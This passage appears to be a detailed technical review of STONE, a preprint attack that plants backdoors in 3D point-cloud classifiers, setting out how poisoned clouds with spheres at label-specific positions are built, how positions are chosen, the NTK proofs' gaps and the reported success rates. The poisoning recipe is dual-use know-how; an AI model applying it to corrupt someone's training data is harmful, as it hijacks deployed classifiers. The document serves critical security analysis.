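For deformation triggers, giving each label a different kind of deformation at the same strength seems more promising than giving each label a different strength. Different strengths would all lie on one scale, as with the corner square in images, and the weakest would be close to a clean object while the strongest would be plainly distorted. To vary the kind of deformation, an attacker could bend different parts of the object with IRBA, or use NRBdoor matrices that skew it in different directions. The victim model would then have to recognise each deformation on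 shapes as different as a lamp and a car, without the original for comparison.

A sphere avoids that problem because it sits in the same position in every poisoned cloud, whatever the object. It may still affect a model that has no backdoor. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* reused existing triggers as ordinary adversarial attacks, without relying on poisoning, and the PointBA-I sphere succeeded in 23.66% of cases, compared with 19.33% for rotation and 9.66% for IRBA. The paper does not specify whether any wrong label counted as a success. If any did, much of the sphere's effect could be general misclassification, which would do little to help an attacker get one particular label out of four.

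## How does STONE make a sphere's position select the label?

STONE takes the sphere from PointBA-I, which has one fixed position and one target class, and gives it a different position for each of N target classes. The attacker chooses the positions and their labels before the victim starts training.

### From a clean cloud to a triggered prediction

Suppose the attacker wants to use a ModelNet40 chair to plant the target "table". They first scale the cloud so that its x, y and z coordinates all lie between 0 and 1, which places the chair inside a cube with sides of length 1. They then look up the centre assigned to "table", for example (0.05, 0.05, 0.05), close to one corner of the cube. The trigger for target n is a set of points on the surface of a small sphere around its centre cₙ:

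Sₙ = { x : ‖x − cₙ‖ = r }, with r = 0.05

The attacker deletes 1% of the chair's 1,024 points, or about 10, spreading the deletions uniformly over the cloud. They add the same number of points on the sphere, so the cloud still has 1,024 points. Finally, they change the label from "chair" to "table".

Shan and colleagues repeat this for a fixed share of the training set. At a total poisoning rate of 1%, they poison about 98 ModelNet40 clouds and pick one of four targets at random for each. Each target gets 24 or 25 clouds on average, but if the picks are independent, one could easily get 20 and another 29 (our arithmetic). At the lowest rate they tested, 0.3%, the average is only seven or eight. Even at 1%, the inserted points make up 0.01% of all the points in the training set.

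The poisoned clouds for all four targets go into the same training set, and the victim trains one model on it in the usual way, for 200 passes through the data in the experiments. To make the trained model label a scan of a car "table", the attacker replaces about ten of the car's points with the sphere centred at (0.05, 0.05, 0.05). To get another target label, the attacker centres the same sphere at the position assigned to that label.

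PointNet's max-pooling may explain why this works. A few points in an otherwise empty corner can change the pooled features, so the final layers only have to link the features from one corner to "table" and those from another to a different label (our reading).

The positions have a fixed meaning only if the victim scales the clouds the same way the attacker does. Shan and colleagues use the unit cube throughout, so their experiments don't test a mismatch. Many developers instead scale each cloud to fit inside a sphere of radius 1, as in the PointNet paper. We think this would move the same corner to different coordinates on different objects and make the pattern harder for the model to learn. A black-box attacker has to guess which scaling the victim will use.

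### Why the position varies and the radius does not

Shan and colleagues set two requirements for the parameter that encodes the label. Changing it must not make the trigger more visible, and must strongly affect the backdoored model so that triggers for different targets don't interfere. They reject the radius because a larger sphere is easier to see. They support the choice of position with a theoretical argument and an experiment in which the attack generally became less successful as they moved the sphere further from its training position.

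They judged the radius unsuitable without testing it. Doubling the radius to 0.1 would still fill only 0.42% of the cube (our arithmetic). We think the second requirement gives a better reason to reject it. Two spheres of slightly different sizes around the same centre put their points in almost the same regions, so they would activate many of the same features. Size also varies in only one dimension, like the brightness of the corner square in images, whereas position can vary in three.

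The abstract describes STONE as "a single trigger" that maps to several labels. The trigger is one shape placed at N positions, and the model may not learn that the shape is the same each time. PointNet processes each point separately, using its coordinates, so it could treat ten points in one corner and ten in the opposite corner as unrelated patterns. PointNet++ also uses coordinates relative to a local centre. We think this would let it detect the same sphere in both places and then distinguish the two by location.

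The sphere's shape may matter little, since Xiang found that the success of an inserted cluster depended mostly on its position. To test this in STONE, one could replace the spheres with small cubes of points in the same places, without retraining the model. If the attack still worked, the label would depend on position alone.

### Choosing the positions

To reduce interference, the attacker wants the centres to be as far apart as possible. Shan and colleagues write this as a maximin problem, in which the attacker chooses the N centres that maximise the smallest distance between any two:

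maximise over c₁, …, c_N: min ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖ for i ≠ j

The STONE paper notes that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. STONE instead uses a greedy algorithm, which makes the best choice at each step and never revises it. The algorithm starts at (0.95, 0.95, 0.95) and repeatedly adds the candidate position farthest from all the centres already chosen, the same rule used in PointNet++'s farthest point sampling.

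The table shows the four published centres in an order consistent with the algorithm. We calculated the distances.

| Step | Centre | Distance to the nearest earlier centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.95, 0.95, 0.95) | – |
| 2 | (0.05, 0.05, 0.05) | 1.56 |
| 3 | (0.05, 0.95, 0.5) | 1.01 |
| 4 | (0.95, 0.05, 0.5) | 1.01 |

The smallest distance is 1.01, but the corners (0.95, 0.95, 0.95), (0.95, 0.05, 0.05), (0.05, 0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.95) are all 1.27 apart, about 26% further (our arithmetic). The greedy algorithm misses this arrangement because its second step picks the opposite corner. That corner is the best choice for two targets, but the better set of four contains no pair of opposite corners.

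With only four targets, the attacker doesn't need a shortcut to choose the centres. The published centres fit a grid in which each coordinate is 0.05, 0.5 or 0.95. This grid has 27 positions and 17,550 possible sets of four (our arithmetic), which a computer can check almost instantly. The poor choice of centres probably matters little for four targets, because the distance experiment found little interference at separations well below 1.01.

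The choice of positions could matter more for larger attacks. If we continue the greedy algorithm on the same grid, the smallest distance between positions falls to 0.90 with five or six targets and 0.64 with seven. Placing eight targets at the cube's corners would keep it at 0.90. Shan and colleagues tested at most four targets, so their experiments don't show how quickly cross-target errors increase as more are added.

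### Two spheres for each target

In STONE's dual-sphere design, each target has a pair of spheres with the same radius. In one of Shan and colleagues' examples, spheres at (0.95, 0.95, 0.95) and (0.95, 0.95, 0.05) together select the class "girl". They argue that combining positions in pairs greatly increases the number of targets the attack can support.

In principle, the 27 positions on the grid above could form 351 different pairs (our arithmetic), but the published algorithm doesn't use most of them. It chooses a separate (x, y) position for each target, again by the greedy method, and places the target's two spheres there at two heights picked at random from 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. Each target therefore occupies its own vertical column. The grid has only nine columns, so this algorithm would support nine targets, compared with 27 for single spheres.

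This arrangement also means that either sphere alone can identify the target, because no other target uses that column. A design that encoded labels in combinations would reuse positions, so that spheres at A and B meant "table" while spheres at A and C meant "lamp". The model would have to detect both spheres to choose the label. We think the second sphere in the published version serves mainly as a backup.

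For four targets on this grid, the algorithm selects the cube's four vertical edges as columns. Neighbouring columns are 0.90 apart, so two spheres at the same height in neighbouring columns are closer together than the single-sphere centres (our arithmetic).

The dual-sphere trigger has about 20 points in a cloud of 1,024, twice as many as the single sphere. When it outperforms the single sphere, the reason could be the extra points rather than the pairing. Testing one sphere with 20 points against two with ten each would separate the two explanations. Shan and colleagues attribute the dual trigger's greater resistance to outlier removal mainly to its extra points, and acknowledge that this trigger is more visible.

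### How visible is a sphere in the corner?

Shan and colleagues calculate that a sphere of radius 0.05 fills about 0.052% of the cube's volume and say this ensures "minimal visual impact". The calculation is correct, but volume is a poor measure of visibility because most of the cube is empty and a point cloud describes only the object's surface. The sphere is a tenth as wide as the cube. Viewed head-on, it covers about 0.8% of the cube's face, 15 times its share of the volume (our arithmetic). If the cube were as tall as a 90 cm chair, the sphere would be 9 cm across, the size of a large orange.

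Visibility also depends on how close the sphere is to the object. If a ball-shaped object just fits inside the cube, the gap between it and a sphere in the corner would be about 0.23, more than twice the sphere's diameter (our arithmetic), so the sphere would appear as a separate clump of points. On a wardrobe that fills the cube, the same sphere would sit just inside one corner and touch three of the wardrobe's faces. It would be much harder to notice there, but clean wardrobes also have points in that region, so the trigger might be harder for the model to distinguish from the object.

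STONE's placement method makes the first situation more likely because it pushes the spheres towards the edges of the cube to keep the targets apart, ignoring where the object is. STONE also uses the same radius and number of points for every object, whereas Xiang fits the cluster's position and spacing to the objects. Moving STONE's spheres closer to the objects would probably make the spheres less conspicuous but leave less room between the targets.

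Before STONE appeared, Fan and colleagues argued that the deformations in earlier 3D attacks would alarm a human inspector. STONE reuses the sphere from one of those attacks, and their objection still applies even if the sphere's volume is low. A direct test would be to ask people to pick out the altered clouds from a mix of triggered and clean ones.

The false labels can also expose the attack, even if nobody notices a sphere. Someone who compares 100 randomly chosen ModelNet40 clouds with their labels has about a 63% chance of drawing at least one of the 98 poisoned ones (our arithmetic). Finding one would be a reason to look more closely, but it wouldn't prove an attack, since datasets also contain accidental labelling mistakes. After training, only the sphere can reveal a triggered input.

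### The preprint's claim to be first

Shan and colleagues posted STONE as a preprint in November 2025. All the STONE results discussed here come from their own experiments, and no other team has confirmed them.

The paper's claims about being first are inconsistent. The abstract calls STONE the first method to put the one-to-N threat into practice on point clouds, but ends with a narrower claim about "dirty-label and black-box settings". The conclusion drops this restriction and claims the first comprehensive framework for one-to-N attacks on 3D point clouds. Only the narrower claim excludes the multi-target version of Fan and colleagues' attack, which does not work in a black-box setting.

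## Why would trigger positions not interfere with one another?

If a model responded the same way to a sphere anywhere in the cube, the attacker could not use the sphere's position to select one of STONE's targets. Shan and colleagues try to rule this out with two lemmas (intermediate mathematical results). According to Lemma 1, moving the sphere away from its training position lowers the model's probability for the target class. According to Lemma 2, that probability tends to keep falling as the distance grows.

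Both lemmas rely on the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how training a network on one input changes its output for another.

### What the neural tangent kernel measures

Suppose a training step adjusts the parameters to raise the "table" score of a chair with a sphere in one corner. The same adjustment changes the scores of other inputs too, and it probably affects a car with a sphere in that corner more than a car without one. For a network with a single output f, the NTK measures this link between two inputs:

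K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The gradient ∇f(x) has one number per parameter, the rate at which f(x) changes as that parameter increases. Multiplying ∇f(x) and ∇f(x′) entry by entry and adding the products gives K. If K is large and positive, adjusting the parameters to raise one output also raises the other. If K is zero, a small training step on x′ leaves f(x) almost unchanged.

K normally changes during training. In theory, it stays almost constant if the network's layers are extremely wide, and a formula then gives the trained network's output directly. For a network that starts with an output of zero and learns to fit its labels under a squared-error loss, the formula is

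f(x) = k(x)ᵀ G⁻¹ y

Here k(x) lists the similarity K between x and each training input, G is the table of similarities between all pairs of training inputs, and y contains the labels. The inverse G⁻¹ corrects for overlap, so near-duplicate training inputs don't count twice.

### STONE's formula as a weighted vote

Shan and colleagues use a simpler formula. For an input X and a target class t, the score is

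φₜ(X) = (A + B) / (C + B)

A is the input's total similarity to the clean training clouds of class t, B to the poisoned clouds, and C to all the clean clouds. The formula weights each training cloud by its similarity to the input, and the score is the share of the total weight that belongs to clouds labelled t.

The formula can also be written as 1 − (C − A)/(C + B). Since C is larger than A, the score rises and falls with B.

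To prove Lemma 1, Shan and colleagues move the sphere from its training position R₀ to a position that doesn't overlap R₀. They argue that A and C stay about the same because the sphere is small and the object hasn't changed. The sphere no longer matches those in the poisoned clouds, so B shrinks to εB, with ε between 0 and 1, and the score falls.

Lemma 2 specifies how B shrinks with the distance d from R₀:

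B(d) ≈ B₀ × exp(−γL²d²)

B₀ is the similarity at the training position, and γ and L are positive constants. As the distance grows, B approaches zero and the score approaches A/C, which is the target-class score from the clean clouds alone.

Earlier research on image backdoors used this kind of argument. *SCALE-UP* (2023), which presents a method for detecting triggered images, uses the same ratio. *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (2023) uses NTK theory to explain which images are most useful to poison. It concludes that a model becomes more confident in the target class when the poisoned training images resemble the triggered test images, which corresponds to a larger B.

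The theorem in *SCALE-UP* applies in the limit where there are as many poisoned samples as clean ones, but STONE's attacker has far fewer. With four targets and 1% of ModelNet40 poisoned, each target has 24 or 25 poisoned clouds, while there are about 9,745 clean clouds in total. For B to equal C, the input would have to be about 400 times as similar to the average poisoned cloud for its target as to the average clean cloud (our arithmetic). The formula allows this, but the proof doesn't show that similarities in a real network differ that much.

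### Extending the formula to several targets

The proof covers only one target. Its opening equation counts a poisoned cloud's vote for t only if the cloud carries that label, but the next step drops this condition, so every poisoned cloud votes for t. A version for N targets has to keep the votes separate (our extension):

φₜ(X) = (Aₜ + Bₜ) / (C + B₁ + … + B_N)

As an invented example, let C be 10 and let A be 0.25 for every class, as if the input resembled each of 40 classes equally. If "table" is the only target and B is 90 at the training position, the score for "table" there is 90.25/100, or 90%. If the sphere moves far enough to lose 90% of its similarity to the poisoned clouds, the score is still 49%. If it loses 99%, the score falls to 11%, and if it loses all similarity, the score is A/C, or 2.5%.

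Suppose "lamp" is a second target with its own position and the same number of poisoned clouds. The attacker puts the "table" sphere in exactly the right place, so B is 90 for "table". For "lamp", B is 90 × s, where s is the similarity between the two triggers.

| Similarity s between the triggers | "Table" score | "Lamp" score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 45% |

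"Table" scores highest each time, but at s = 0.9 its lead is small enough that the shape of a particular object could reverse the result. An uneven split of the poisoned clouds could also reverse it. If STONE's random assignment gave "table" 20 clouds and "lamp" 29, the "table" sphere would produce "lamp" whenever s exceeded 20/29, or about 0.69. The multi-target formula therefore supports STONE's strategy of keeping the positions apart, provided that distance makes triggers less similar.

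### Gaps in the proof

As we read it, the proof does not establish the link between distance and similarity. Lemma 1 introduces ε as a number below 1, which already assumes that moving the sphere reduces the similarity. The rest of the lemma is correct arithmetic, but it shows only that the score falls if the similarity falls.

Lemma 2 tries to justify the reduction with a rule for measuring similarity:

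K(X, X′) = exp(−γ‖Φ(X) − Φ(X′)‖²)

Φ turns a point cloud into a list of features, and γ controls how quickly similarity falls as the features diverge. Shan and colleagues use this rule to approximate the NTK. They do not calculate the NTK or specify Φ for PointNet, PointNet++ or DGCNN, so the proof doesn't depend on how these networks process a cloud. Calculating the gradients for triggered clouds in a trained PointNet would show directly whether K falls as the spheres move apart.

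The proof then assumes that Φ is Lipschitz continuous near R₀, which means that a small move of the sphere can change the features only by a limited amount. Leaving out a smaller correction term, the condition is

‖Φ(X′(R)) − Φ(X′(R₀))‖ ≤ L × ‖R − R₀‖

This condition limits how much the features can change. Similarity falls as the features change more, so the condition also gives a lower bound on similarity, exp(−γL²d²). Lemma 2 requires an upper bound, but the proof treats the lower bound as the actual value.

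A network that detects a sphere equally well everywhere and ignores its position is a counterexample to the lemma. Its features don't change when the sphere moves, so it satisfies the Lipschitz condition for any L. But the similarity stays at its maximum, and the sphere triggers the same target from every position. To exclude such a network, the proof would also need to assume that moving the sphere changes the features by at least some amount.

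The Lipschitz condition is also local, describing only small moves around R₀, where the correction term is negligible. Even the closest of STONE's four published centres are 1.01 apart, so the features' response to a tiny shift is little evidence of how they respond to a move from one side of the cube to the other.

Shan and colleagues assume that the sphere is so small that moving it barely changes a cloud's similarity to clean data. But the sphere must still have a large effect on the features. Otherwise, a triggered chair would resemble clean chairs more than it resembles a car with a sphere, and the few poisoned clouds could not outweigh the clean ones. A and C could still stay constant if the effect were equally large at both positions, which seems plausible for two empty corners but less so if the sphere moves from a corner into the object.

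The paper calls the decline of B in Lemma 2 "exponential", but the formula contains the square of the distance, so the decline is Gaussian. If B has fallen to 10% of its original value at a distance of 0.26, it falls to 0.01% at 0.52 under a Gaussian, but only to 1% under a simple exponential (our arithmetic). A Gaussian is also flatter near the training position, so small placement errors reduce B less.

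### How the vote differs from actual NTK regression

The weighted vote leaves out G⁻¹, so even with a suitable similarity function it differs from the result that NTK theory gives for a trained network. Statisticians call both formulas "kernel regression", which may explain the confusion. *SCALE-UP* also presents the weighted vote as the NTK solution, so the substitution did not originate with STONE.

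The missing inverse matters most when triggers are similar. Suppose a training set has only two triggered clouds, one labelled "table" and the other "lamp", and each has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.9 to the other. The vote gives the first cloud a "table" score of 1/1.9, or 53%, and a "lamp" score of 47%. Kernel regression with the inverse gives it exactly 100% and 0%, because it fits every training label whenever G has an inverse (our arithmetic).

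Nearby triggers are still riskier in the second method because it relies on small differences that a new object could obscure. But NTK theory does not imply that these triggers must interfere as strongly as the vote suggests. A network trained on both positions might learn to separate spheres that are much closer together than STONE's.

### Moving the sphere in an experiment

Shan and colleagues also tested the effect of distance directly. They trained PointNet on ModelNet10 with three randomly chosen target classes, 2% of the data poisoned and the sphere fixed at (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The ASR was close to 100% when the test sphere was in the same place. They then moved the test sphere to six other positions along the cube's diagonal without retraining the model.

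The ASR was lower at all six positions and generally fell as the distance increased. Shan and colleagues treat 5% as the highest acceptable ASR, which gives a "critical distance" of about 0.26, beyond which one trigger should rarely activate another's label. They note that the figure applies only to this model and data.

The distances in the paper do not match the trigger positions. All three coordinates are equal at each position, so the distance from (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) is √3 times the difference in one coordinate. The point (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) is 1.21 away, not 0.87 as the paper reports. The table shows our calculations for all six positions.

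| Printed position (each coordinate) | Printed distance | Actual distance of that position | Position that fits the printed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 1.21 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.8 |

Each printed distance matches the next position in the list, and the last one matches (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), a position that does not appear in the paper. Choosing a different training position on the diagonal would not remove the mismatch, because the first row would require each coordinate to be 0.7 and the third would require 0.8.

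There are at least three possible explanations:

- The distances are correct and the positions are wrong. The sphere was then at (0.75, 0.75, 0.75) when the ASR reached 5%, and the critical distance is 0.26.
- The positions are correct and the distances are wrong. The result labelled 0.26 then came from (0.7, 0.7, 0.7), and the critical distance is 0.35.
- The team tested seven positions, but the paper omits the last position from one list and the largest distance from the other. In this case, 0.26 is correct if the graph pairs each result with its true distance.

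The critical distance is therefore either 0.26 or about 0.35. The error makes little difference to the four-target attack, because the smallest gap between the published centres is about three times the larger figure. Neighbouring positions on the grid of 27 are 0.45 apart (our arithmetic), which is also above both figures, but by a much smaller margin.

### What the experiment leaves open

The choice of positions is a bigger problem than the misprint. The line from (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) passes through the middle of the cube, where most of the object is, so moving the sphere away from its training position also moves it towards the object and often into it. We think the ASR could fall because the object hides the sphere, even if distance alone had little effect. STONE's published centres all lie near the edges of the cube, so the relevant test would move the sphere from one empty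 edge or corner to another.

The experiment also used one training position, so it does not measure cross-target errors. In a one-to-N attack, the second position has its own poisoned clouds, which train the network to give a different label there. This should help the network separate nearby triggers, so 0.26 may be larger than the gap a real attack needs. However, a model with several targets has learned to treat any sphere near the edge as a likely trigger. It might give one of the target labels to a sphere in an unfamiliar place, an error this experiment cannot detect.

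Shan and colleagues link the measurements to the lemmas by treating the ASR as an estimate of the model's predicted probability, but these are different quantities. If a model gave every triggered cloud a 40% probability for "table" and 50% for "chair", the ASR for "table" would be zero. A gradual fall in probability can therefore appear as a sudden fall in ASR. The results support the claim that position matters, but they are weak evidence for the formula in Lemma 2 because many other formulas also predict a fall with distance.

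### Could max-pooling keep the positions apart?

PointNet's max-pooling suggests another explanation, which no one appears to have tested for STONE. A sphere changes a pooled feature only if one of the sphere's points has a higher value for that feature than every point of the object.

The table illustrates this with three features and invented values.

| Cloud | Highest values on the sphere | Pooled features |
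|---|---|---|
| Chair without a sphere | – | 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 |
| Chair with a sphere in corner 1 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 | **0.9**, 0.5, 0.7 |
| Chair with a sphere in corner 2 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.6, **0.8**, 0.7 |
| Chair with a sphere inside the seat | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 |

The spheres in the two corners raise different features, so the final layers can link the first feature to "table" and the second to "lamp". The sphere inside the seat changes nothing because the chair already has a higher value for every feature. In this account, two positions interfere when their spheres raise the same features. Distance matters only because spheres that are far apart tend to raise different features.

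The explanation is less complete for the full PointNet, because the sphere could change the transformation that its alignment networks apply to the whole cloud. PointNet++ and DGCNN also use max-pooling, but they combine neighbouring points first, so a sphere's features depend on its shape and surroundings as well as its position.

An experiment could distinguish the max-pooling account from one based on distance alone. By our calculation, the positions (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.9, 0.38) are both 0.52 away from the training position (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). If only distance matters, the ASR should be about the same at both. If max-pooling is responsible, we expect a higher ASR at the second position, which is usually empty and shares two coordinates with the training position. Researchers could also record which features take their maximum from the sphere and check whether removing those features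 disables one target without affecting the others.

### When overlap between triggers helps

STONE treats any similarity between triggers as a source of error, whereas Schneider and colleagues' binary codes create similarity on purpose so that image classes reinforce one another's triggers. The weighted vote cannot represent this benefit, because in the multi-target formula, similarity to another target's poisoned samples only increases the denominator, which lowers the intended target's score.

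A network can do better by learning the parts of a trigger separately, such as the bits of a code. An attack like STONE might benefit from this if it had more targets. The cube's corners could act as a three-bit code, with each coordinate either low or high. If an attacker used all eight corners, half of the poisoned clouds would have a sphere with a high x coordinate, and we think the network could learn that property from all of them. STONE's published positions do not test this, because two of the four are halfway up the cube.

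## How is attack success measured, and what do the reported numbers show?

A triggered cloud can miss its intended label because the sphere had too little effect or because the model responded to it as if it were another target's sphere. Both failures lower the attack success rate (ASR) by the same amount, so an attack with several targets needs more measures than an attack with one.

### Five measures and a worked example

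For a trigger aimed at target class t, let Sₜ be the test inputs whose true class is not t, and let U be those whose true class is not the target of any trigger.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| ASR for target t | ASRₜ = (inputs in Sₜ with f(T(x, t)) = t) / (all inputs in Sₜ) |
| Mean ASR | (ASR₁ + … + ASR_N) / N |
| Worst-target ASR | min(ASR₁, …, ASR_N) |
| Clean accuracy | ACC = (test inputs with f(x) = y) / (all test inputs) |
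| Cross-target error rate | CTEₜ = (inputs in U with f(T(x, t)) = a different target) / (all inputs in U) |

We chose to restrict the last formula to U because, when a lamp carries the "table" trigger and the model labels it "lamp", the model may have kept the true label rather than confused two triggers.

Suppose a classifier has three classes and an attacker has planted backdoors with two target classes, "table" and "lamp". The results below are invented and assume 100 test clouds per class.

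| Trigger | True class | Labelled "chair" | Labelled "table" | Labelled "lamp" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Chair | 97 | 2 | 1 |
| None | Table | 4 | 95 | 1 |
| None | Lamp | 2 | 2 | 96 |
| "Table" | Chair | 6 | 90 | 4 |
| "Table" | Table | 0 | 99 | 1 |
| "Table" | Lamp | 2 | 88 | 10 |
| "Lamp" | Chair | 3 | 9 | 88 |
| "Lamp" | Table | 1 | 25 | 74 |
| "Lamp" | Lamp | 0 | 1 | 99 |

Clean accuracy is (97 + 95 + 96)/300, or 96%. The "table" trigger succeeds on 90 chairs and 88 lamps, so its attack success rate (ASR) is 178/200, or 89%. The "lamp" trigger succeeds on 88 chairs and 74 tables, so its ASR is 162/200, or 81%. The mean ASR is 85% and the worst-target ASR is 81%.

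The cross-target error rate, measured only on the chairs, is 4% for the "table" trigger and 9% for the "lamp" trigger, with a mean of 6.5%. The "lamp" trigger fails on 12 chairs. Nine of these get the other target's label, which the ASR alone would not show, so interference causes most of the trigger's failures on chairs.

### Which test inputs count

Shan and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of triggered samples from non-target classes that the model assigns to the target. Lin and colleagues divide by all the clean samples, including those already in the target class, so a table with the "table" trigger counts as a success if the model still labels it "table". In the example, including these samples raises the two ASRs to 277/300 and 261/300, and their mean from 85% to 89.7%.

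The size of the inflation depends on the number of classes. With C classes of equal size, 1/C of the test inputs already belong to the target class. If they all keep their label when the attacker adds the trigger, then

ASR over all inputs = ASR + (1 − ASR)/C

The table shows how many percentage points this adds (our arithmetic).

| Classes | Added if the true ASR is 90% | Added if it is 50% | Most it can add |
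|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The choice of definition matters for weak attacks on small datasets, but makes little difference for strong attacks or attacks on ImageNet-1K. For example, we calculate that IU's ASR of 23.3% on CIFAR-10 would be about 15% if the target class were left out.

Shan and colleagues' definition becomes ambiguous when there are several targets. "Non-target classes" could mean every class except the one the trigger is aimed at, or every class except the N targets. On ModelNet40 with four targets, the test would cover 39 classes under the first reading and 36 under the second. The second reading would leave out cases in which the attacker makes the model classify an object from one target class as another target class.

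Uneven class sizes can also hide failures in the overall ASR. Rockets and caps are rare in ShapeNetPart. If the test set has similar proportions, an attack could fail on all of them and its ASR would drop by less than one percentage point (our arithmetic). Measuring ASR separately for each original class would better test whether an attack is universal.

### Total and per-target poisoning rates

If the attacker poisons Mₜ of the H training samples for target t, the per-target poisoning rate is Mₜ/H. The total rate is the sum over all targets, which is N times the per-target rate when N targets have equal shares. Shan and colleagues use a total rate of 1% in their main comparison, or 0.25% for each of four targets. In their experiment on the number of targets, the per-target rate is 1%, so the total rises from 1% with one target to 4% with four. With four targets on ModelNet40, "1%" therefore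 means about 98 poisoned clouds if it is the total rate and about 394 if it is the per-target rate (our arithmetic).

A third convention, which Li and colleagues use for their clean-label attack, measures the rate within the target class.

### STONE's results with four targets

The table gives the main results, as percentages, at a total poisoning rate of 1%. We took the worst-target values from the ASRs that Shan and colleagues list for each target.

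| Dataset | Network | One sphere: mean ASR | Worst target | ACC | Two spheres: mean ASR | Worst target | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | PointNet | 94.4 | 90.5 | 86.5 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 87.9 |
| ModelNet40 | PointNet++ | 95.6 | 91.8 | 89.7 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 90.2 |
| ModelNet40 | DGCNN | 97.5 | 93.5 | 91.6 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 92.0 |
| ModelNet10 | PointNet | 95.6 | 92.1 | 90.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
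| ModelNet10 | PointNet++ | 95.6 | 91.4 | 93.2 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 93.3 |
| ModelNet10 | DGCNN | 98.5 | 96.7 | 93.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 94.0 |
| ShapeNetPart | PointNet | 99.1 | 96.7 | 98.3 | 99.8 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| ShapeNetPart | PointNet++ | 96.1 | 92.5 | 98.8 | 99.3 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| ShapeNetPart | DGCNN | 98.5 | 96.7 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.5 |

On all three networks, the attack success rate for every target is at least 90.5% with one sphere and 98.1% with two. These rates are high for an attacker who has altered about 25 ModelNet40 clouds per target. The abstract's "up to 100%" refers to the best case, two spheres against PointNet on ModelNet10.

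The two-sphere design has the higher mean in all nine comparisons, which would be unlikely if the designs were equally good. Its extra points could explain the advantage.

With one sphere, PointNet's ASR on ModelNet40 ranges from 90.5% to 99.2% across targets, although Shan and colleagues write that the ASR varies minimally between targets and that the attack has no bias towards any class. By our arithmetic, sampling error on the lower figure is only about 0.6 points, so chance in the choice of test clouds can't explain the gap. The second target also has the lowest ASR in five of the six ModelNet40 results. We think its class or its position may be harder to learn, or the random assignment may have given it fewer poisoned clouds. The tables identify the targets only as T1 to T4, so readers can't check whether the weaker ones resemble each other.

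The missing cross-target error rates matter less for two spheres than for one. Every cross-target error is also a failed attack, so with two spheres, where the mean ASR is 99.4%, at most 0.6% of triggered inputs can be such errors. With one sphere and PointNet on ModelNet40, the attack on the weakest target fails 9.5% of the time. Those failures would show that the sphere positions interfere only if the clouds get another target's label instead of keeping their true one.

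### What does it cost to add targets?

The effect of the number of targets was tested on PointNet with one to four targets, with 1% of the training set poisoned for each target. The mean ASR was at least 99.4% in every case. On ModelNet40 with one sphere, it fell slightly, from 100.0% with one target to 99.8%, 99.5% and 99.4% with two, three and four.

Shan and colleagues present this as evidence that the attack scales, and attribute the steady ASR to the fixed per-target rate. But the attacker's total budget also quadruples. Combining the two experiments separates the effect of adding targets from the effect of spreading the same budget across more targets. All figures below are mean ASRs for PointNet.

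| Design | Dataset | 1 target, 1% in total | 4 targets, 1% in total | 4 targets, 4% in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sphere | ModelNet40 | 100.0% | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| One sphere | ModelNet10 | 99.9% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One sphere | ShapeNetPart | 100.0% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Two spheres | ModelNet40 | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Two spheres | ModelNet10 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Two spheres | ShapeNetPart | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

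With one sphere on ModelNet40, increasing the number of targets from one to four lowers ASR by 5.6 points if the total poisoning budget stays the same, but by only 0.6 points if each target keeps its own 1% budget. Most of the loss seems to come from having fewer poisoned examples per target rather than from interference between positions. This is our reading of single results. The ASRs in the last column are also all close to 100%, so the experiment has little power to detect interference that might appear with less poisoned data.

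Four targets are also too few to show how many the method can handle before it fails. At 1% of the training set per target, ten targets would reach the paper's 10% limit (our arithmetic). An experiment with eight or ten targets at a fixed total rate would test both crowding and dilution. Ten targets would cover every class in ModelNet10.

### Lower and higher poisoning rates

Shan and colleagues also varied the total rate between 0.3% and 4%, again with PointNet and four targets. The ASR rose quickly as the rate increased to 2%, then levelled off close to 100%. At a rate of 0.3%, the ASR was as high as 90% on some datasets and stayed above 50% in the hardest case. Two spheres did better than one at this rate, especially on ModelNet40.

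In ModelNet10, 0.3% of the training set is 12 clouds, or an average of three per target. If the attacker picks each cloud's target independently at random, there is about a one-in-eight chance that at least one target gets no poisoned clouds (our arithmetic). The result at this poisoning rate could therefore change substantially with a new random draw, but the paper gives no range over repeated runs.

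ShapeNetPart was the easiest dataset to attack and ModelNet40 the hardest. ShapeNetPart has fewer classes and more objects than ModelNet40, so poisoning the same percentage of the data gives the attacker more poisoned clouds. The paper suggests that ShapeNetPart's detailed part labels and more uniform distribution of objects may explain the result. Neither suggestion is convincing, because a classifier trained on whole-object labels doesn't use the part labels, and the dataset's classes differ greatly in size.

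The number of poisoned clouds doesn't fully explain the results, though. The attack reached 100% success on ModelNet10 with about 120 poisoned clouds, a 3% poisoning rate, but needed about 394 to come close on ModelNet40 (our arithmetic). ModelNet40's extra classes or larger amount of clean data probably made the backdoor harder to learn. Varying the amount of clean data while holding the number of poisoned clouds constant, much as Souly and colleagues did for language models, would distinguish these explanations.

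### Choosing the checkpoint with the attacker's knowledge

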